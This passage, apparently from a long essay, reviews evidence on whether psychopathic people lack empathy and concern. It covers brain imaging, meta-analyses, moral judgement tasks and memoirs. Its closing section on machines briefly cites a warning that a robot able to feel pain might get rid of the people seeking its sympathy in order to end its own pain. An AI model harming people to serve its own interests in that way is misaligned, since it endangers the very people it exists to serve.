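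Larsen's review left out brain scans and bodily measures, but he criticised the scan research separately in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*. He and his colleagues collected 38 studies of brain structure in people assessed with the checklist and found that 64 per cent of the 791 reported effects were null. They then looked at 45 review articles. On average, only 9 per cent of the effects mentioned in these articles were null, and 19 articles mentioned no null effects. A lawyer who relied on these articles would have got a very misleading picture. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) also reports mostly null results for the medial frontal cortex, which includes the region where damage can produce acquired sociopathy.

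Still, 36 per cent of the effects were not null, which is far more than chance would produce. Larsen argues that these positive results often point in opposite directions and may be due to drug use, medication or head injuries. Radecki and colleagues, for example, found that psychopathic people's cortex had a larger surface area, whereas earlier researchers had mostly reported less grey matter. But drug use seems not to explain the larger surface area, since the difference remained after they took it into account. In any case, surface area was unrelated to how much sympathy the men reported, so this research provides little evidence about feeling.

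Studies of how the brain *responds* are more relevant, but their results vary too. In *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, women prisoners watched scenes of people being harmed or helped. The more psychopathic women didn't show significantly weaker responses to harm in the amygdala or the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The amygdala result isn't good evidence against Decety's findings, because the researchers detected no amygdala response in any of the women, so there was nothing that could be weaker in the more psychopathic ones. More psychopathic women did have more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as Decety's psychopathic men had when imagining someone else's pain. This region is active in deliberate thinking, so both groups may have been working out what they saw instead of reacting to it, though that is only a guess.

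Circularity is a further problem. Maibom points out in *What Can Philosophers Learn from Psychopathy?* that lack of empathy is itself an item on Hare's checklist. Suppose a prisoner shrugs when an interviewer asks about the man he stabbed, and the interviewer gives him 2 points for callousness. An hour later, the prisoner ticks a box on an empathy questionnaire to say that he doesn't often feel sorry for people. Scores like these correlate partly because both measure the same lack of concern. The problem is worse in studies like those that Shukla and Upadhyay pooled, where the same person fills in one questionnaire on psychopathy and another on empathy, and some of the questions may be nearly identical.

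Total scores on the checklist include irrelevant items, which tend to hide the link between psychopathy and low feeling rather than exaggerate it as circular items tend to. A man can get a high total without scoring much on the emotional items. If he feels as much for other people as the average prisoner, including him in the psychopathic group makes the group look more normal.

Questionnaires and interviews may not identify the same people as high in psychopathy. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite work in which self-reported interpersonal and emotional traits shared less than 3 per cent of their variation with clinicians' ratings of those traits. If that is right, a student who describes himself as cold may have little in common with a prisoner described as cold by a psychologist. So a correlation of −0.35 among students and a null result among prisoners needn't conflict.

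People can also lie. Eisenbarth's team mentions evidence that people with psychopathic traits are better than others at faking their answers to make a good impression. But a prisoner who wanted to look good would exaggerate his sympathy, which would make psychopathic men look more like everyone else. Radecki's high scorers reported less sympathy despite any such incentive. So lying explains the null results better than the positive ones.

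Finally, most of these studies compare prisoners with other prisoners. Around 90 per cent of Radecki's participants said they had committed a violent crime, so even the men with low scores were hardly typical of the public. If violent offenders feel less for others than the average person does, comparing them with each other will understate how far the most psychopathic differ from the public. Studies outside prisons don't fully resolve the question, however. *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy*, by Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues, looked at research on psychopathic traits in the general population because earlier findings on empathy for other people's pain had been inconsistent.

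### Replies to Larsen

Larsen has since claimed that psychopathy itself is a "zombie idea", one that persists even though the evidence has refuted it. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* quotes him as saying that researchers have refuted "virtually every single claim about psychopathy" or failed to find support for it.

The forensic psychologist Ava Green replied to Larsen in The Conversation in 2026. She accepts that the evidence on empathy is inconsistent but blames the tests, because choosing the right word for a photograph of a face is very different from deciding whether to return a frightened old woman's savings. Green suggests that a psychopathic person may have some basic empathy but be able to "completely switch it off" when that suits him. If so, he would pass Larsen's tests and still feel nothing for his victims.

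This suggestion fits Meffert's result, but it could explain the opposite result just as easily. If a psychopathic man does badly on a test, he lacks empathy, and if he does well, he has switched it on for the occasion. Green's account therefore needs to predict *when* the feeling will disappear. For instance, it might make the testable prediction that his response to a stranger's pain will drop as soon as he can make money by causing it, and drop further than other people's do.

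Researchers have already looked outside the laboratory. *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research* discusses a 2026 study in which Vize and colleagues repeatedly asked people in two samples about their feelings and their interactions with others during their daily lives. Psychopathic traits explained very little of what they reported feeling or doing at a given moment. So Green can't assume that studying everyday life will reveal the missing deficit. But these people weren't in prison, and reports of a person's own mood over an ordinary week may have little to do with how he reacts when someone else is hurt.

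Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist interviewed by The Marshall Project, complains that Larsen has no convincing alternative explanation for why a small number of people commit so many crimes. That is a fair objection to a critic of the diagnosis, but it doesn't help show that those people lack feeling. Impulsiveness, drug use or criminal friends could lead someone with ordinary sympathy for others to commit many crimes.

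Larsen and his critics are partly arguing about different claims. He worries especially that courts and parole boards may keep a man locked up for longer because an expert has said that he lacks empathy. If the expert means that the man *can't* feel for others, the evidence doesn't support her, and Larsen is right to object. The weaker claim, that people rated high on Factor 1 *usually* feel somewhat less sympathy than other people, has better support, from Radecki's prisoners and from Campos and Pasion's meta-analysis. But it is about averages, so it would be unsafe to use it to predict how much a particular prisoner feels.

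People labelled psychopathic may also differ from one another in how much they feel for others. In their 2023 survey of 515 adults outside prison, Campos and colleagues separately measured three traits that some researchers regard as the parts of psychopathy. People high in meanness reported less cognitive and affective empathy. Those high in disinhibition (acting on impulse) reported less cognitive empathy only, and those high in boldness reported less affective empathy but more cognitive empathy. Two people could therefore have similar total scores even if one feels little for others and the other is impulsive but warm.

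van Dongen (2020), in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, argues that researchers should stop grouping people only by their outward behaviour and also use what they can measure of the underlying processes. To find out whether someone can care without feeling, they would have to start with people who respond weakly to others' distress even when told to attend to it, whatever their scores on Hare's checklist.

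## What does psychopathy show about concern without feeling?

If psychopathic people neither feel for others nor care about them, it is tempting to conclude that the nurse on the burns ward would stop caring once her drug took effect. The inference has four steps:

1. Psychopathic people don't feel bad when others suffer.
2. They aren't concerned about others' suffering.
3. They aren't concerned about it because they don't feel bad.
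4. So an ordinary person who stopped feeling bad when others suffered would stop being concerned about them.

Step 1 is too strong. The evidence supports only the claim that people rated high on callousness and shallow emotion usually feel somewhat less for others. Some of that evidence may also be about the wrong feeling, because many experiments measured how much people sweated or startled while looking at someone in distress, and those are signs of stress or fear rather than sympathy. The philosopher Heidi Maibom therefore suspects that psychopathic people may mainly lack personal distress. But people who give a kidney to a stranger also report unusually little personal distress, so having little of it doesn't by itself make someone indifferent.

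A defender of the inference can restate it as a matter of degree, saying that psychopathic people feel less and so care less, and that the nurse would too. That version is more plausible, but it still depends on steps 2 and 3.

### Aggression

The usual evidence that psychopathic people lack concern is what some of them have done. A man who beats up a shopkeeper isn't much concerned at that moment about the shopkeeper's pain. If a lack of feeling explains such violence, people with less empathy should generally be more aggressive.

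People with less empathy are more aggressive, but only slightly. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, combined 106 results from studies of students, offenders and other adults, and found a correlation of −0.11 between the two. With a correlation of that size, about 53.5 per cent of the less empathic half of people would be above the median for aggression, compared with 46.5 per cent of the more empathic half. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

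Vachon and colleagues point out that most of this research relies on a few questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Unreliable questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, which is rather poor, the true correlation would still be only about −0.16. So random error alone probably isn't hiding a strong link. But correcting for random error doesn't help if the questionnaires measure the wrong thing, such as how people like to see themselves.

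Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) pooled 192 results from children and adolescents in *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits*. The correlations between empathy and aggression ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the kinds of empathy and aggression. Callous-unemotional traits predicted aggression better, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.37. Since these traits include callousness as well as shallow emotion, not caring may predict aggression better than not feeling does. However, a teacher who has just seen a boy hit someone may also be quicker to call him callous, which could inflate these correlations.

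These figures allow a rough check on step 3. Among adults, Shukla and Upadhyay found a correlation of about −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy. If psychopathic traits led to aggression only by lowering empathy, we would expect them to correlate with aggression at about −0.35 × −0.11, or 0.04. That is roughly a tenth of the correlation that Ritchie's team found for callous traits in young people. The fraction could easily be wrong, because the numbers come from different people and questionnaires, but low empathy would have to matter far more than it appears to if it explained most of the link between psychopathic traits and aggression.

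This makes sense, because lacking a pang of concern doesn't give anyone a reason to attack. The nurse on her drug has no more motive to burn a patient than she had before taking it. Taking pleasure in others' misfortunes or resenting their good fortune is different from feeling nothing, and *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* reports that people who have either reaction are more aggressive, even after allowing for how empathic they are.

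Studies of offenders show a similar pattern. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) pooled 38 studies of 6,631 people and found that offenders differed from other people more in cognitive empathy (by 0.43 standard deviations) than in affective empathy (0.19). The meta-analysis by Campos and Pasion also found a larger difference in cognitive empathy.

Aggression is in any case a poor measure of concern, because a man may punch a stranger to protect his brother, while someone who never hits anybody may step over a woman who has collapsed on the pavement. To test step 2 properly, researchers would have to see whether psychopathic people make any effort to relieve suffering when they gain nothing by it.

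### Knowing that it is wrong

Researchers have also asked psychopathic people what they think is wrong. James Blair, who proposed the violence inhibition mechanism, used a task designed for children. A child hears about one pupil who talks in class and another who pulls someone's hair, and the experimenter asks whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually say that the talking would be fine but the hair-pulling still wouldn't. They distinguish moral rules from conventions, which an authority can suspend.

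Blair expected psychopathic people to treat both kinds of rule as conventions. If other people's crying has never upset you, a rule against making them cry may seem like a rule against parking on a double yellow line. The psychopathic offenders in his small study did fail to separate the two kinds of rule, but they tended to say that breaking *any* rule was wrong, no matter who allowed it. Blair thought they were trying to seem reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that one could equally conclude that these men saw every rule as a moral one.

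Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a list of bad acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, so that they couldn't try to impress the experimenter by condemning everything. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) reports that an offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the acts, but his IQ did. Those who scored higher on the affective psychopathy items did somewhat worse, which gives Blair's theory a little support.

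Levy objects that in the new task the offenders had to say which acts ordinary people would consider wrong, and no longer what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can answer that kind of question about a society whose morals she rejects. The offenders also knew that half of the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier. Levy predicts that psychopathic people would deny that some moral rules apply to them if they had nothing to gain by pretending. He may be right, but his argument mainly shows that a good score isn't evidence of moral belief, not that the offenders lacked such beliefs.

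Other tests have found small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people. Some studies tested moral reasoning by asking, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife and which reasons matter most. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly less weight to principles such as human rights (a correlation of 0.10 with atypical answers). Other studies used dilemmas such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to push him (a correlation of 0.16).

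A willingness to push could mean that someone cares a lot about the five people on the track, or that he doesn't much mind killing the man on the bridge. The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, was designed to separate these. In the model, a person decides by the consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she follows the moral norm with probability *N*, and if she does neither, she leaves things alone with probability *I*. The chance that she pushes the man to save five people is

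*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

If pushing him would prevent only a smaller harm, such as damage to a parked car, both the consequences and the norm count against it, and the chance that someone pushes him is (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

As an invented example, suppose Anna has a *C* of 0.4 and an *N* of 0.5, Ben has a *C* of 0.25 and an *N* of 0.2, and each has an *I* of 0.5. Both will push the man to save five people 55 per cent of the time, but Anna will push him to save the car 15 per cent of the time, and Ben 30 per cent. A researcher who used only the usual dilemma would think Anna and Ben were alike, although Ben cares less about both the five people and the rule. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with this model, links psychopathy to weaker sensitivity to moral norms. It also describes a study that asked some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether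 society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's beliefs about society's standards and the standards they held themselves.

The results also depend on what people are asked. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do in a dilemma but not in what they judged to be right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that dilemmas about trains test abstract principles and have little to do with distress. When participants were asked directly about causing distress, psychopathy did affect their judgments, especially about frightening people.

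Questionnaires about which considerations matter to people when they decide whether something is wrong are also closer to the question of concern. Marshall and colleagues report that more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm and fairness in both a large online study and a study of offenders. In another study, they gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity as well. So some of them seem to care less about harm in particular, while others may care less about morality in general.

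A team led by Maaike Cima found that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much like everyone else, and concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. The answers support the claim that they know right from wrong, but the main evidence that they don't care is still their crimes.

### Three memoirs

Some people who describe themselves as psychopaths or sociopaths have written books about it. They are unusual witnesses, because each wrote well enough to find a publisher and had reason to make the story interesting.

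Patric Gagne, a former therapist, describes in *Sociopath* (2024) how she stole, broke into houses and stabbed a schoolmate with a pencil. She says she has never had much guilt or empathy and had to learn them the way one learns a foreign language. In an interview that year, she said that not caring about other people's pain didn't make her want to cause more of it. She follows rules because she likes living in a society that has them. She says she loves her husband and children.

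An American lawyer writing as M. E. Thomas describes in *Confessions of a Sociopath* (2013) leaving a baby opossum to drown in her swimming pool. She had noticed it and could easily have helped, so this is clearer evidence that she lacks concern than an outburst of temper would be. But she also writes that she gives a tenth of her income to charity, teaches Sunday school and loves her family. Her church expects members to give a tenth, so her giving may reflect her religion more than concern for the recipients.

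James Fallon, a neuroscientist, found a brain scan that resembled those of psychopathic killers and learned that it was his own. In *The Psychopath Inside* (2013), he describes taking his brother to a cave in Kenya linked to the deadly Marburg virus without telling him about the danger. Fallon went into the cave too, so he may have been reckless with both their lives. After learning about his scan, he tried to treat his family better by stopping to ask himself what a considerate person would do. He said he did this partly out of pride, to prove that he could. His wife was pleased, and he was surprised that she didn't mind whether he was sincere.

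Fallon's experiment shows how kindly a person can act without concern. By his own account, he was pursuing the sort of goal Batson's team tried to rule out when they tested whether people help in order to feel proud. If his wife had become ill and nobody could have known how he treated her, pride might have given him much less reason to be kind.

None of the three is a clear example of someone who cares without feeling. Gagne and Thomas say they love the people they seem to care about, and love is usually partly a feeling. Their remarks about not caring are also hard to interpret, because "I don't care" can mean "I feel nothing" or "I wouldn't do anything about it". Psychologists need to ask about feeling and willingness to act separately to find out whether they go together.

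### Why feeling and concern might both be missing

Suppose step 2 is true of at least some people, who feel little when others suffer and won't go to any trouble to help. It still doesn't follow that their lack of feeling is why they lack concern.

If Blair is right, a child who isn't upset when others cry may grow up knowing that pain is bad for people without treating that as a reason to act.

The feeling of concern could instead depend on concern itself. Someone who doesn't follow football isn't disappointed when the local team loses, because he doesn't care who wins. Similarly, a stranger's pain may fail to upset a psychopathic man because it doesn't matter to him. In a 2015 study by Jean Decety and two colleagues, the early part of psychopathic people's electrical brain response to others' pain was normal, but the later part, which reflects continued attention, was weak. They seem to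 have noticed the pain and then lost interest, which fits this suggestion.

Maibom thinks psychopathic people's lack of feeling for others may be an extreme form of something ordinary. People who adore their dogs eat pork from factory farms without much distress, and slave owners could be tender towards their own children. Some child molesters sympathise with women who have been raped but not with children. These people seem able to feel for others, but not for those they want to use. If psychopathic people want to use nearly everybody, they might feel for hardly anyone, even though nothing is wrong with their capacity to feel.

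A common cause could also weaken feeling and concern separately, such as a gene, a neglectful childhood, or a difference in a brain region that has more than one function. If such a cause correlated at 0.6 with feeling and at 0.6 with concern, the two would correlate at 0.36 with each other, even if neither affected the other. Giving someone the feeling would then not increase their concern.

Finally, the person may have some concern that he fails to act on. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, review the influential theory that psychopathic people have trouble adjusting their behaviour once they are set on doing something. Robert Hare describes a man who realised on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned a shopkeeper to steal some beer. A merely selfish man would have gone home for his wallet rather than risk prison.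 This man seems to have thought only about getting the beer, and not about the consequences even for himself. But most people refrain from violence without having to think about it, so narrow attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These explanations predict different things.

| Why he doesn't help | If he began to feel bad at others' pain | If he came to care about one person | If someone pointed out the suffering |
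|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feeling he never came to care | He would start to care | He would need to feel for her first | Little change |
| He doesn't care, so nothing upsets him | He would only want relief | He would start to feel for her | Little change |
| A common cause weakened both | He would only want relief | He might still feel little | Little change |
| His attention or self-control fails | The pang might remind him to help | He may care already | He would help |

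An experiment of the kind in the second column would be the most useful, because it is roughly the nurse's case in reverse. Experimenters would make a callous person feel bad at a stranger's pain, let him leave if he liked, and see whether he stayed to help. Harma Meffert's team told psychopathic people to empathise but didn't test whether they then became more willing to help.

More than one explanation may be true, because psychopathic people differ. Many researchers distinguish *primary* psychopathy, marked by low anxiety and shallow emotions, from *secondary* psychopathy, marked by anxiety, impulsiveness and quick reactions. In several studies, the secondary group was more violent. Yet people in this group don't necessarily lack feeling for others, and one study found that they pay a good deal of attention to emotional faces. People who feel a lot may therefore commit much of the violence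 that makes psychopathic people seem unconcerned.

### Feeling or reason

Philosophers have used the same evidence in an older dispute about whether morality rests on feeling or on reason. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Shaun Nichols argues that moral judgment depends on both feeling and knowledge of rules. On his view, ordinary people know a rule against hurting others, and their emotional response to suffering makes it seem more serious than a rule about talking in class. Psychopathic people know the rule but lack the response, so the rule doesn't seem especially serious to them.

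Nichols tested the idea with disgust. Most people say that a dinner guest shouldn't spit in his water glass and then drink from it, even if the host allows it. Nichols found that people who weren't easily disgusted were less likely to say this. This suggests that feelings can make a rule seem independent of authority. But it shows that a rule can seem serious even if it has little to do with anyone's suffering, so it is better evidence about moral rules than about concern.

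Jesse Prinz goes further and holds that moral judgements are themselves emotional. When a psychopathic man says that stealing is wrong, Prinz thinks he is repeating what other people say, without the guilt or anger that would make it his own judgement. Prinz can explain this by a general shallowness of emotion, including emotions about one's own conduct, so he can still deny that morality needs *empathy*. If he is right, psychopathy is a bad guide to the nurse, who can still feel guilty about breaking a promise and angry with a careless surgeon.

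Jeanette Kennett (2002) draws the opposite lesson. She compares psychopathic people with autistic people, who may find it hard to tell what others feel but often try conscientiously to do what is right. She concludes that psychopathic people lack a proper regard for reasons. In her view, they don't grasp what it is to have a goal that still matters tomorrow, so they neglect their own interests as well as other people's, as Hare's man with the beer did.

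The comparison with autism is weaker than it seems, because people who have difficulty reading others' feelings may still feel concern for them. An autistic woman may miss the signs that a friend is upset, but be very distressed when she learns of it. Victoria McGeer, replying to Kennett, also argues that autistic people's moral seriousness has its own emotional roots, such as a strong attachment to order. Kennett's account of psychopathy may also be too sweeping, since many psychopathic people plan well enough to run a long fraud.

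Maibom's version of the rationalist reading is more modest. A person with narrow attention who is pursuing a goal can't keep many other considerations in mind, and may forget the welfare of whoever is in the way. She doesn't think this settles the dispute in favour of reason, because people also learn to make good decisions by fearing bad outcomes. If a man ignores a threat because he isn't afraid of it, philosophers can call this a failure of feeling or of reasoning, and the evidence fits both descriptions.

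In his account of blame, David Shoemaker separates judging that an action reveals a bad character from holding the person accountable for it. He thinks we can rightly despise a psychopathic man for his cruelty, but that anger at him is out of place because he can't appreciate from the inside why his victims' suffering matters. This argument depends on the strong claim that the man *can't* feel for them. If he can but usually doesn't, the argument for excusing him from accountability is much weaker.

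Levy gives a different reason for thinking that psychopathic people deserve less blame. He argues that they have trouble mentally revisiting their past and imagining their future, so they don't fully understand what it is to be a person with a life that extends over time. They can intend to harm a person, but the harm they have in mind is more like harm to an animal. Levy notes that other philosophers would still blame them, since a complete disregard for others may be exactly what deserves blame.

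Neither excuse would apply to the nurse if she took her drug and began to neglect people. She would still remember what their pain used to mean to her and know what a ruined month is. Most of us would be angry with her, which suggests we wouldn't think she had become a psychopath.

### Losing a feeling after learning from it

Step 4 moves from people who may never have had much feeling for others to a woman who had it for years. That difference may matter, as it does with deafness and speech. A person born profoundly deaf may never learn to speak, but someone who goes deaf at forty goes on speaking, although her pronunciation may drift because she can't hear herself. Similarly, people whose brains were injured in infancy had worse moral judgement than people injured as adults.

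Blair's theory, which seems to favour the inference, also predicts a contrast. In the model of how a child learns not to hit, the aversion *V* changes only when she hits someone and he cries. Suppose that by thirty her *V* is 10, and that crying then stops bothering her, so λ falls to 0. *V* stays at 10 if she never hits anyone, because she never has the experience that would teach her that crying no longer bothers her. If she does hit people, she unlearns the aversion quickly. With a learning rate of 0.3, *V* falls to 7 after one incident and to about 1.7 after five.

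This would be worrying for a nurse, because patients cry out every time she changes their dressings. But she also has reasons to treat them gently that she didn't learn in this way, and the model omits both those reasons and any wish to relieve pain she didn't cause. If Persson and Savulescu are right that people have to renew their concern, hers might fade over years, as the deaf woman's pronunciation does.

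The drug also changes only one thing about the nurse, her pang of concern, whereas a psychopathic prisoner may be impulsive, fearless and used to getting his way by force. But the drug removes that pang completely, while he probably just feels less than average. Studies of people like him therefore can't show what happens when the feeling is gone entirely, just as studies of short sleepers can't show what happens to people who never sleep.

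### Machines

Some writers apply the inference to artificial intelligence. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argued in a 2023 newspaper essay that AI without consciousness would be sociopathic. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed building robots that are themselves vulnerable and can share others' feelings. In *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024; journal version 2025), Stewart compares AI's simulated empathy to a psychopath's. He thinks that only a being with a biological nervous system can fully understand what suffering means.

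The psychopathic prisoners Decety scanned responded strongly when they imagined their own fingers caught in a door. They had interests of their own to put ahead of other people's. A machine that felt nothing might have no such interests, so comparing it with them doesn't show whether it would be callous or caring.

Giving an AI feelings might not help. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, report the hope that machines with feelings would understand human values better, but consider the benefits of building them speculative. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, warn that a robot able to feel pain might act to end its own pain, perhaps by getting rid of the people who wanted its sympathy. Its motive would be the one Mandeville attributed to the person who saves a baby from the fire. It would help others only if helping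 were the easiest way to end its own pain.
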